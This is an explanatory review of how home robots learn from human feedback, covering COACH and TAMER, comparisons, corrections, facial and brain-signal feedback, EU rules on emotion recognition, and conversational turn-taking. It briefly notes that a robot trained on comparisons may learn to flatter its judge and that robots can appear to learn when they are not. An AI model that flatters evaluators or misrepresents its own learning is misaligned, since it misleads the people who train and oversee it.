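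The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so it wasn't actually learning. For two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw a middling dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers then compared the ratings for the first step of that route, which was identical for everyone.

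People who had been watching the bad dog gave this step an average score of +9.8, while those with the middling dog gave it −18.3 and those with the good dog gave it −10.8. So people praised or criticised the same step depending on how they thought the dog usually behaved. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback.

They propose that people's ratings approximate the advantage, which falls as the learner's own average rises. Suppose the dinner robot can leave the empty bowl where it is, take it with a clatter, or take it quietly, and that these are worth 0, 5 and 10. Subtracting the robot's present average from each gives the following ratings:

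| What the robot usually does | Average value | Leave the bowl | Take it with a clatter | Take it quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bowl | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes it quietly | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A robot that used to do nothing gets +5 for the clatter, while one that normally manages without the noise gets −5. Parents do much the same when they applaud a young child's first wobbly attempt at carrying a bowl but wouldn't applaud a ten-year-old for the same thing. The last column shows praise for the best action fading to nothing as the robot masters it. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainers did give less feedback over time, but Sophie's players gave more over most of the session, so feedback doesn't always fade.

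The dog experiment supports this account only in part. The middling dog's step had the lowest average rating, though the difference from the good dog's was not statistically significant. Only the group with the bad dog clearly differed from the others. If people had rated only advantage, the middling dog's step should have scored about 0, because it was doing what it always did, and the good dog's should have scored lowest. People seem to compare the learner partly with its own past and partly with what they want from it, so they may get annoyed when a dog takes the long way round for a third time.

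### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". Many reinforcement-learning programs have two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates whether each action went better or worse than expected. COACH removes the critic and puts the person in its place. The policy has adjustable numbers, θ, and after feedback *f* the algorithm changes them by

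Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*a* | *s*) / π(*a* | *s*)

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π is the direction that makes the action more probable. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The robot takes some actions more often than others and so receives more feedback on them, and dividing by π compensates for this.

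If the feedback equals the advantage, this procedure settles on a policy that no small change would improve. The proof also holds if the trainer measures actions from another baseline, as long as that baseline depends only on the situation and not on the robot's action. This is useful given how the middling dog's trainers behaved. A parent who is a bit too demanding, but equally so about every action, still pushes the policy in the right direction on average.

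TAMER copes less well when a teacher's praise shrinks. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, so TAMER predicted a high rating for staying. Next they taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying until it was below its prediction for moving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely, so it would better suit a family whose praise becomes less enthusiastic over time.

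### Working out which action the praise was for

By the time a person praises or corrects a robot's action, the robot is usually doing something else. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made between 6 and 24 further decisions before the feedback arrived. Working out which earlier actions the person was responding to is called credit assignment.

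TAMER does it by spreading the rating over recent actions according to how likely each one is to be the target. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that people responded after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. Actions lasted about 0.15 seconds. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action is too recent to have caused it and gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds ago. The minimum reaction time rules out the last 0.05 seconds of it, which leaves 0.1 seconds, or a quarter of the 0.4-second range. The two actions before that lie wholly within the range:

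| When the action took place | Part within the 0.2–0.6 second range | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.3 seconds ago | 0.1 seconds | 25% |
| 0.3 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.6 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

COACH shifts feedback back by a fixed number of decisions, six for the TurtleBot, and then uses an eligibility trace, a running record of earlier decisions in which each decision's weight fades over time. At each step the algorithm multiplies the old record by λ, a number slightly below 1, and adds the latest decision. MacGlashan and colleagues used two traces. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, which halves a decision's weight in a little under half a second. For a special reward of +4, λ was 0.9999, so a decision from two minutes earlier still kept about 70% of its weight. The trainer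 could therefore praise either what the robot had just done or everything it had been doing.

With these tools, the trainer taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time to check them. Three were fairly simple, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it. The fourth was to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the fifth, going to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot had already learned to follow the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave it the +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others.

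However, the trainer was a co-author who knew what kind of feedback COACH was designed to use. The paper describes the results as qualitative and doesn't report how often training would succeed with other people. The researchers had also hand-designed the robot's visual features around the colours of the two objects. The trial therefore shows that a skilled trainer can teach a robot this way very quickly, but not whether a parent without that expertise could.

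Neither method works for longer delays. If the parent comes back from the kitchen after five minutes, sees the child still eating and says "well done", the robot can't use assumptions about reaction times to find the moment it decided to leave the plate. The long trace would reach back that far, but it would also reward everything else the robot did in those five minutes, even mistakes such as bumping into the dog. The parent can easily fix this by saying "Thanks for leaving her plate."

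### Comparisons instead of ratings

A parent could also watch two ways of clearing the table and say which was better. The usual method assumes that each has an underlying score, R, and that the person tends to choose the one with the higher score, though not always:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If the robot gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the formula gives about an 88% chance that the parent will choose A. If the parent chooses B, the robot raises B's score and lowers A's, changing both more than it would have if the parent had chosen A. After many comparisons, the robot can use the scores as a reward.

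Comparisons avoid much of the trouble with shifting standards. In the table above, the rating for a clatter falls from +5 to −5 as the robot improves, but the clatter is always 5 points better than leaving the bowl, because the parent subtracts the same average from both options. However, a single comparison carries very little information, which was Turing's complaint about rewards and punishments, and it can't show that both options were terrible. A robot that learns to win comparisons may also learn to flatter the judge, which is a danger with any kind of approval.

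Asking people to compare robot behaviours seems to work best after some other kind of teaching. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), a review of robot-teaching studies, describes a system in which people first demonstrated a task and then answered questions about which behaviour they preferred. It performed much better than a system that learned only from demonstrations, and its users were more satisfied. The demonstrations gave the robot something sensible to do, and the questions covered cases the demonstrations had missed.

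### Pushes, words and taking over

When the robot's hand is already moving toward the child's plate, a parent is unlikely to wait for two options to compare. They will probably grab its wrist and move it to the bowl. This correction shows the robot both that its plan was wrong and what would have been better. The robot can treat it as a comparison in which the person preferred the corrected movement to the original one, and update its scores with the same formula. The robot tutoring experiment by Fukushima and Tani, in which the tutor pushed only where the robot was going wrong, suggests that such corrections can be effective for teaching motor skills.

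A push changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the parent was correcting. The parent may have moved the arm because of the plate, or because the robot's elbow was about to knock over a glass. If the robot changes its estimate of everything that differed between the original and corrected movements, it may learn to avoid that whole side of the table.

Spoken feedback can help a robot work out which goal its teacher has in mind. Thomaz's thesis describes Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face, which learned tasks such as turning on a set of coloured buttons. Leonardo kept several hypotheses about the goal, and after each attempt it leaned forward and waited. If the teacher said "Good", the hypothesis it had acted on gained support. If the teacher said "Not quite", the teacher was supposed to lead Leonardo through the rest of the task, and Leonardo then treated the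 completed attempt as a new example of how to do it properly. This relies on the teacher staying to finish the task, which is reasonable to expect in a laboratory but less so at home at the end of the day.

Robot models use corrections in a similar way. A robot trained only on recordings of people doing a task will make a small mistake, end up in a situation the recordings never showed, and then make a bigger mistake. Dallas and colleagues credit a 2011 method called Dataset Aggregation with starting the move away from training only on recordings. It let robots ask an expert what to do during the task, so they also learned from the situations their own mistakes had led to.

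In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described Recap, a method that applies this to a vision-language-action model. The model first learns from demonstrations. Then it attempts the task on a real robot, while a person watches and takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and Recap calculates the advantage of each action from these estimates. Training labels actions as good or bad by their advantage, and the first model is then prompted to produce good ones. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

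COACH asks a person to estimate the advantage. Recap gives most of that work to a model and has the person step in only for emergencies, which takes much less of their time. However, it labels everything the person does while taking over as good. That's reasonable when a trained operator is helping a robot make coffee. At a family dinner, though, the father may take over and remove a child's plate while the mother tells him to leave it alone, and Recap would still label his action as good. A model that measures progress towards an empty table would also count removing the plate as progress, whether or not the child had finished.

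### When the teacher misjudges what the robot has learned

All these methods assume that people have a fair idea of what they are teaching. Dallas and colleagues examined how often that holds by comparing when robots learned with when their teachers would have thought they did. Some robots in their review never learned from the interaction. Some updated once, after the whole lesson, and others at intervals during it. None learned only through continuous updates, which is how people tend to imagine teaching, although a few combined continuous learning with feedback at particular moments.

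Robots can easily mislead people about whether they are learning. In three of the studies, gaze or other responsive behaviour made the robot seem to be adapting when it wasn't. People exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it, but this had no effect on what the robot did later. A robot may also be learning all the time in steps too small to see, and its teacher may keep repeating a lesson it has already learned. The review is preliminary and covers 20 studies that its authors selected from one paper's reference list. It infers much of what the teachers believed from how each robot behaved. It shows that apparent and actual learning can differ, but not how often they do.

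The mismatch matters more when feedback depends on the learner's policy, because people can only judge the policy they think the robot has. Suppose the father believes that the robot now always takes the bowl quietly, when it usually leaves the bowl on the table. One evening it takes the bowl with a clatter. This is an improvement, worth +5 relative to the robot's actual average, but he says "Careful!" and the robot receives −5. COACH can still work if he is equally strict about everything, because he would then give −10 whenever the robot left the bowl. But people notice a clatter and rarely notice a bowl that stays where it was. If he criticises the noise but not the inaction, the robot will learn that doing nothing is safest.

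A robot can reduce this risk by showing what it has and hasn't understood. Thomaz's thesis reports an experiment in which people taught Leonardo the names of coloured buttons. In one condition it used its gaze and gestures to show what it was attending to, and in the other it moved only when the task required it. When people wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo still looking at the red one, they quickly named the red one instead, which avoided teaching it the wrong word. People made more errors when Leonardo gave no such signs, and often didn't discover them until it pressed the wrong button. Leonardo's gaze helped because it showed what the robot was really attending to, just as Sophie's showed when it was really uncertain. A household robot that updates its policy only overnight should tell the father that he'll see the difference tomorrow, rather than nod along as though each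 remark had already changed it.

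## Reading reactions that are not meant as teaching

Most of the reactions a robot sees in a family are not meant to teach it. When the robot reaches for a child's plate, the mother may frown, the father may glance at the child, and the child may pull the plate closer. Such reactions, called implicit feedback, take no effort from the family, and they continue on evenings when nobody has the patience to praise or correct the robot. But the robot has to work out what they mean and whether they are about the robot at all.

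To learn from a reaction, the robot first records the person's face, voice or brain activity and matches the recording to what it was doing at the time. A program trained on earlier reactions then converts the recording into an estimated reward, or into a probability that the person has just seen a mistake. The robot uses that number to update its policy, much as it would use deliberate praise.

### From a frown to a reward

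To train such a program, researchers need reactions to events whose value they already know. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues got these reactions by paying 17 people, mostly computer science students, according to how well a simulated taxi did. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. It kept choosing at random which of the three to drive toward, so it often headed for a roadblock or a parked car. The researchers told the participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

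Software measured each person's face and head movements, and a neural network learned to predict from them which of the three events had happened. The network received no information about the game, so other researchers could in principle use it for a different task.

People often reacted before a crash because they could see it coming. Reactions clustered between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, a much wider span than the usual delay in deliberate feedback. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Smiles were common but didn't clearly go with either, which is a problem for earlier systems that counted every smile as praise. Reactions to losing $1 and $5 also looked much alike. A robot might therefore be able to tell from a parent's face that something has gone wrong, but not how serious the mistake is, such as whether it has dropped a spoon or handed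 the child a bottle of pills.

People find these reactions hard to read too. Six of the researchers watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, and tried to rank the objects by value. Five did better than chance on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin.

Because each reading is weak, the taxi combined many of them. Suppose the dinner robot thinks it equally likely that the family minds it taking unfinished plates and that they don't. It takes one, and the network says there is a 70% chance that the mother's expression is a response to something bad. The robot should now be 70% sure that the family minds. After three such readings, it should be

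0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

sure. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. If the mother has a headache and frowns all evening, three frowns are hardly better evidence than one.

Cui and colleagues tested this method live with ten new observers. For nine of them, the taxi earned more than it would have by acting at random, and for seven, the ranking of the objects it favoured at the end of the session would lead to the best behaviour. They also applied the network to a real robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. When they pooled the observers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight arm movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These results are encouraging for a network trained on 17 people. But the observers had a financial stake in the outcome and nothing to do except watch, while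 parents at dinner are usually looking at their food or at each other.

### Rewards decoded from brain signals

When people see a mistake, electroencephalography (EEG) electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used these signals to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. A decoder estimated the probability, *p*, that a viewer had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward based on 1 − *p*.

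The researchers added this to a sparse reward, which the arm earned only by completing the task, with a penalty for collisions. They compared the combination with the sparse reward alone and with a dense reward that they programmed to score the arm's path as well. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signals, 54% with the dense reward and never with the sparse reward alone. For most of the 12 people whose EEG they used, the decoder was 70% to 90% accurate, even though it had learned from the other 11 people's data.

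The 12 people's EEG was recorded while they watched a different robot, not the simulated arm. The researchers took these recordings from an older public dataset and replayed them during training. The paper doesn't explain how recordings of perceived errors were matched to the arm's actual errors. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well a person could train a robot this way in real time.

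*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used the same dataset but changed the reward to 0.5 − *p*. The change was sensible because an action with an 80% chance of being an error earned 0.2 under the old formula and earns −0.3 under the new one. The arm succeeded 22% of the time with a sparse reward, and 37% when the brain signals had a weight of 0.3. At a weight of 0.5, success fell to 14% but the arm had the fewest collisions, and the researchers suggest it had become too cautious. The best weight in the earlier experiment was 0.7, so builders probably have to find the right weight for each task. Results varied so much between runs that small differences between weights mean little.

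In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 25 people as they watched or steered a simulated robot arm and two video-game agents. Each person wore a headband that uses infrared light to track blood flow in the front of the brain. From these recordings, the researchers' programs distinguished good from bad behaviour with an average F1 score of 67%, a measure that combines the share of bad cases a program catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Calibrating the programs with a little data from the person being recorded raised the average score by 17%. The researchers haven't yet used the signal to train a machine. The signal also lags five to seven seconds behind events, so a robot could be doing something else by the time it appears.

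### Detecting errors from faces

A family is more likely to accept a camera than electrodes. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) studied whether bystanders' faces could reveal that a robot had made a mistake. They showed 30 people short videos, of which a third showed robots failing, a third showed people failing and a third showed no failure. Each viewer wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin, and software reconstructed the whole face from the camera images. The researchers discarded five people's data, in some cases because the cameras were badly adjusted or large earrings got in the way.

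The best program was 65.8% accurate at judging whether viewers it hadn't seen before were reacting to a failure. A program using an ordinary webcam reached 60.6%. Neither figure is impressive, because a program that always answered "no failure" would have scored about 58%, the share of the data that came from videos without a failure.

Training on 5% of one viewer's data raised accuracy for that viewer to 84.7%. But the researchers drew this 5% at random from the same session as the test data, so the program had probably been trained on many moments within a second or two of those it was tested on. It might be less accurate on another day. The viewers were also watching videos, and people may react differently to a robot in the same room.

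### Why most alarms can be false

The fewer mistakes a robot makes, the harder they are to detect reliably, because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose 5% of a robot's actions are errors, and a detector that monitors people's faces catches 80% of them but also raises a false alarm on 10% of correct actions. Out of 1,000 actions, the detector catches 40 of the 50 errors and raises 95 false alarms on the 950 correct actions. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real.

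The bystander experiment had far more errors than this. Its program's average accuracy for new viewers was close to that of a program that catches two thirds of errors and raises no alarm for two thirds of other actions. With that accuracy, fewer than 10% of alarms would be real if 5% of actions were errors. Even with the personalised accuracy of about 85%, only about 23% of alarms would be real.

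A second cue, such as people's voices, can help. The table shows what would happen over the same 1,000 actions if the robot also had a voice detector exactly as good as its face detector.

| What the robot treats as an error | Errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Face or voice alarm | 48 | about 181 | 21% |
| Face and voice alarms together | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
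| Face and voice together, if half the false alarms coincide | 32 | about 48 | 40% |
| Face alarm that the person confirms, answering correctly 95% of the time | 38 | about 5 | 89% |

The 77% holds only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. At a family dinner they often won't, because one joke can make the father grimace and groan at once, misleading both detectors. Researchers are working on combining cues. For example, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) set a shared task of detecting robot failures in conversations from several kinds of signal.

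Asking is more reliable, but it takes up people's time. A robot that makes 100 movements while clearing the table would ask 13 or 14 questions, nine or ten of them needless. If it asked only when both detectors agreed, it would ask about four questions, assuming the detectors' mistakes were independent, but it would miss more errors. Asking doesn't help with errors that nobody visibly reacted to.

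Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot that detected changes in facial expression and remarks such as "you missed it". It ignored any reaction that came more than three seconds after it had last moved. After any other reaction, it paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said nothing was wrong, it became temporarily less sensitive to facial expressions.

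They compared it with a robot that waited for people to report errors, with 14 participants using each. While building a bench with a person, both robots eventually learned of every error, but the one that watched for reactions took an average of 9.0 seconds and the other 11.2. The robot that watched for reactions learned of 38.5% of the errors by asking unprompted questions, and people reported the rest. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but participants generally liked being asked, even when nothing was wrong. One was relieved not to have to tell the robot that it had made a mistake. They used the robot for less than an hour, though, and a family that liked the question at first might find it annoying within a few days.

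False alarms do less damage to slow learning than to immediate decisions. If every face alarm counts as −1, an error averages −0.8 and a correct action −0.1, so over many dinners the robot can still learn which actions are better. But this works only if the false alarms are spread evenly across actions. If an older brother pulls a face every time the robot picks up the ladle, the robot will learn not to pick it up.

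### Reactions to something other than the robot

Outside the laboratory, people react to many things besides a robot's errors. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors, but also to their companions, their phones, passers-by and coffee made correctly. Some were visibly pleased when the robot managed a step it had previously got wrong, and a few mistook its firm grip on the cups for an error.

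Smiling was almost useless for telling errors from normal operation. People smiled at 60% of the errors, and in 62% of the interactions they smiled when there was no error. Grimaces were much more informative, since they followed 21% of errors and never appeared otherwise. People reached in to help the robot in 44% of the errors, but never when it was working properly. The average reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error first became visible, and the delay varied enormously, so a program that checked only the next few seconds would miss many reactions.

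Groups were harder to interpret because people in them spoke about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.1 for people on their own. But groups also made informative comments on 96% of the errors, such as what had caused them, compared with 15% for people alone. A robot that understands speech may therefore learn more from a group's conversation than from facial expressions.

Knowing where someone is looking should also help, because a mother who frowns while looking at her phone is probably not reacting to the robot. *EDITH* (2026) describes a system that lets robots follow people's gaze and other nonverbal signals through smart glasses. The coffee-robot researchers suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share. This would filter out one person's bad mood, but not a group's laughter at a joke. It would also give less weight to the reaction of a shy child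 who is the only one to mind losing the plate.

### Differences between people and cultures

People differ in how much they show and in what they mean by a given expression. Cui and colleagues cite research on cultural differences in recognising facial expressions, and warn that their method may work badly for groups missing from its training data. Their observers were aged 18 to 28. The bystander study included people from 11 nationalities and a much wider range of ages, but its 25 usable participants were too few to measure how well the method worked for each group.

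Calibrating the robot to each person is the obvious solution, and it improved results for both faces and blood flow. But labelled examples are hard to get in a home, because no one will ask the grandfather to watch 30 videos. The robot could get them from the answers to its questions. If it asks whether something is wrong and he laughs and says no, it learns a little about what his scowl means. Calibration doesn't settle whose reactions should count most, though, and a robot that simply adds them up will favour whoever has the most expressive face.

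### Legal limits on inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that is allowed to read emotions from faces at a family dinner could therefore be illegal in a classroom. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved non-binding guidelines on it two days later (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

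The ban was still in force in December 2026, although the EU had changed other parts of the Act that year. The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the changes postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The delay also matters for home robots, because the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it doesn't ban it.

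Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the guidelines, detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does. EMPATHIC is hard to classify because its network goes straight from facial movements to a reward without naming an emotion. A builder could argue that it infers only how well the task is going, while a regulator could reply that inferring a low reward amounts to inferring displeasure. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because the network works only because people's faces show how they feel about what happened.

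Whether a robot may read people's emotions under EU law depends on both the setting and the method. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists tracking customers' emotions as outside the ban, so a café's robot could read customers' faces but not those of the staff. The same limit may apply to a robot in the home of a family that employs a nanny. Inferring emotions from written text is also outside the ban, so a classroom robot could still ask pupils to type what they thought of its help.

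## Learning when to speak, act and wait

A family also reacts to how long a robot takes. If a mother asks, "Could you take that?" and the robot stands still for two seconds, she may think it didn't hear her or doesn't want to help. If it reaches too soon, it may grab the child's plate before the mother adds, "once she's finished". Turn-taking, the coordination of who speaks or acts when, shapes how the robot's actions affect people and how people interpret them.

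### What a delay communicates

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the typical gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds, although preparing even one word takes 600 or more. *Breathing for answering* reports that starting a simple sentence about a picture takes 1,500 milliseconds. Waiting for the other person to fall silent would be too slow, because a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence and 350 more to choose between two replies prepared in advance. Listeners must therefore predict the end of a turn and start planning before it comes. Levinson and Torreira cite an EEG study in which people began preparing to respond about halfway through predictable turns, some 1,200 milliseconds before the end.

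The comparison makes quick turn-taking seem slightly more impressive than it is. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that naming pictures in a laboratory differs from conversation, and that many quick turns are only an "mm-hm" or start with a filler.

Because quick replies are normal, a slow one is informative. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) cites a study of English replies to requests, offers and invitations. Overall, 63% of the replies were welcome, but about two thirds of the replies that took 700 milliseconds or longer were refusals or otherwise unwelcome. On these figures, a long delay is about 3.4 times as likely before an unwelcome reply as before a welcome one.

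Bögels and colleagues also tested whether listeners use this information as they wait. They recorded the EEG of 32 Dutch speakers who heard requests and invitations from real telephone calls, followed by "yes" or "no" after 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. Compared with a quick "yes", a quick "no" produced a brain response typical of unexpected words. This difference disappeared after the longer silence, which suggests that the listeners had begun to consider a refusal. A later brain response still differed between "no" and "yes" at both delays.

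A robot could use such delays as evidence. If it asks, "Shall I take your plate?" and the father pauses for a second before saying "OK", he may not mean it. But people misread silences too. *Subsequent Actions Engendered by the Absence of an Immediate Response* describes a Mandarin-speaking husband who suggested hotpot for dinner. After 3.2 seconds of silence, he asked his wife, "You don't want to?" She said that wasn't it and asked where they would go. A robot's own silence is even more misleading, since it usually means that a computer is still processing.

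### The trouble with waiting for silence

The simplest rule is to reply once the person has been silent for a fixed time. One second is a common choice, according to the review *Turn-Taking Modelling in Conversational Systems* (2025). The difficulty is that people also pause in the middle of a turn. Studies have repeatedly found that the lengths of such pauses roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which short pauses are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average is *m*, the share of pauses that last longer than a threshold *t* is

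P(pause > *t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

For the average pause in speech, 400 milliseconds is a reasonable round number. *Transition Duration in Turn-Taking* reports a mean silence of 459 milliseconds when the same speaker continues and 315 when another takes over. The table also shows a hesitant speaker whose pauses average twice as long.

| Silence threshold | Pauses interrupted, average 400 ms | Pauses interrupted, average 800 ms |
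|---|---|---|
| 700 ms | 17% | 42% |
| 1,000 ms | 8% | 29% |
| 1,500 ms | 2% | 15% |
| 3,000 ms | under 0.1% | 2% |

If a person pauses three times during a request, a robot that replies after 700 milliseconds of silence has a 44% chance of interrupting at least once. Waiting 1,500 milliseconds reduces the chance to about 7%, but delays every reply by at least a second and a half, even the reply to a plain "yes". *Voice Activity Projection Model with Multimodal Encoders* (2025) cites findings that people consider agents that respond too early less agreeable and more assertive.

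No single threshold can suit both "yes" and "Could you take the…". Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, let the wait depend on how finished the person sounds. Suppose the robot gives a probability *p* that the turn is over when the silence begins. As the silence lasts, the probability rises:

P(finished) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(−*t*/*m*))

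The system compares the expected costs of speaking and waiting. It speaks once

(1 − P(finished)) × C < P(finished) × *t*

where C is the cost of an interruption. In their live system, C was 5,000, which made cutting someone off as bad as leaving a gap of five seconds. With that value and an average pause of 400 milliseconds, the robot would wait as follows:

| What it has heard | Probability that the turn is over | Wait before speaking |
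|---|---|---|
| "Could you take the…" | 10% | 1.39 seconds |
| "Could you take that…" | 50% | 0.76 seconds |
| "Could you take that, please?" | 90% | 0.28 seconds |

Raux and Eskenazi tried the method on a public telephone line for bus times, comparing 171 calls under the new rule with 148 under a fixed threshold of 555 milliseconds. The new rule shortened the average delay by 193 milliseconds. Interruptions also fell slightly, though possibly by chance. Most callers to a bus line want a time or a stop, so their turns are easier to predict than turns in a family's conversation.

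### Wording, pitch and gaze

A robot has to estimate the probability *p* from cues. On the bus line, the most useful cue was wording, since "I'm leaving from" is obviously unfinished. Ordinary talk is harder because a sentence can be complete at more than one point. "Could you take that" is a full request, and so is "Could you take that to Grandma". The speaker's pitch and rhythm often show where they mean to stop.

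Children seem to use the melody of speech before they can use much of the wording. Levinson and Torreira describe experiments that tracked the eyes of children watching two people talk. Children under three were better at anticipating the next speaker when they could hear only the melody than when they could hear only the words. By three they anticipated as well as adults, who did best when they could hear both. This suggests that a developmental robot could also start with melody, and learn something about turns before it understands much language.

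*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a study of ten languages in which people answered questions sooner when the questioner was looking at them. But Levinson and Torreira found it hard to substantiate the popular idea that speakers hand over the turn by looking back at the listener.

A robot can give these cues as well as read them. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) describes a robot face called Kismet. It looked away and blinked when it began a turn, and made eye contact and raised its eyebrows when it was ready to give up its turn. People slowed down to a pace Kismet could handle, and there were fewer interruptions and awkward pauses. A slow robot that signals its pace may cause fewer problems than a somewhat faster one that doesn't.

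### Predicting who will speak next

Newer systems learn the cues from recorded conversations. A voice activity projection model takes audio from both speakers and predicts, typically ten times a second, which of them will be talking over the next two seconds. It divides those two seconds into four intervals, and each speaker may be talking or silent in each one, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. Nobody has to label the training data, because the recording shows who spoke next.

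In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) combined such a model with TurnGPT, a language model that estimates from the words alone whether a turn is complete. Their robot could reply within half a second when the cues were clear and wait up to three seconds when they weren't. It also began preparing possible replies while the person was still talking, and discarded those that no longer fitted.

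The robot used the same predictions to handle sounds the person made while it was speaking. It considered the next 0.6 seconds and the following 1.4 seconds separately. If the person was likely to be speaking in both periods, the robot treated the sound as an interruption and stopped at the next word. If the person was likely to be speaking only in the first, the sound was probably encouragement, such as "yeah", and the robot carried on. After stopping, it recorded which words it had spoken so that it didn't later assume the person had heard the rest.

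Skantze and Irfan had 39 adults discuss ethical dilemmas for seven minutes with this system and seven with a conventional one that used a silence threshold. The new system's median response time was 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 for the conventional one, and people felt interrupted by 6.9% of its turns, compared with 16.6%. A better predictor can thus reduce both delays and interruptions, which changing the threshold cannot do. Twenty-seven people preferred the new system and nine preferred the old one. Some of those nine liked the old system's red light, which showed when it wasn't listening.

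The researchers may have influenced these preferences by telling people that they could talk to the new system as they would to a human and warning them that the old one might cut them off. Participants didn't rate the old system as significantly slower, despite the extra second. The robot asked most of the questions, and people may find it natural for a questioner to take time to think. A robot that hesitates after a request may make a worse impression.

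### Robots in shopping malls

Field tests come closer to the noisy conditions of a family dinner. In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) trained a projection model on conversations with added background noise and put it in a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese mall. On one day the robot used only a cloud speech recogniser to decide when visitors had finished speaking, and on the other it also used the new model. With the model, the average response time fell from 2.14 seconds to 1.15. Fifteen visitors rated each version on a seven-point scale, and the faster one averaged 6.13 for smooth conversation, compared with 4.67 for the slower one. The versions did not differ significantly on 12 of the 15 items rated, and since each ran on only one day, the crowds may have differed too. Visitors couldn't interrupt the robot,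 because its microphone was off whenever it spoke.

In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (January 2026), Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira tested two ways for a robot to fill the wait before its reply. One was a stock phrase such as "yeah" or "I see". The other was a short preface based on what the visitor seemed to want, such as "The burger shop…" for someone who had mentioned McDonald's.

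| Robot's first words | Average time to first words | Average gap before the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 2.45 seconds | none |
| Stock phrase | 0.94 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| Preface that fits the request | 1.15 seconds | 0.43 seconds |

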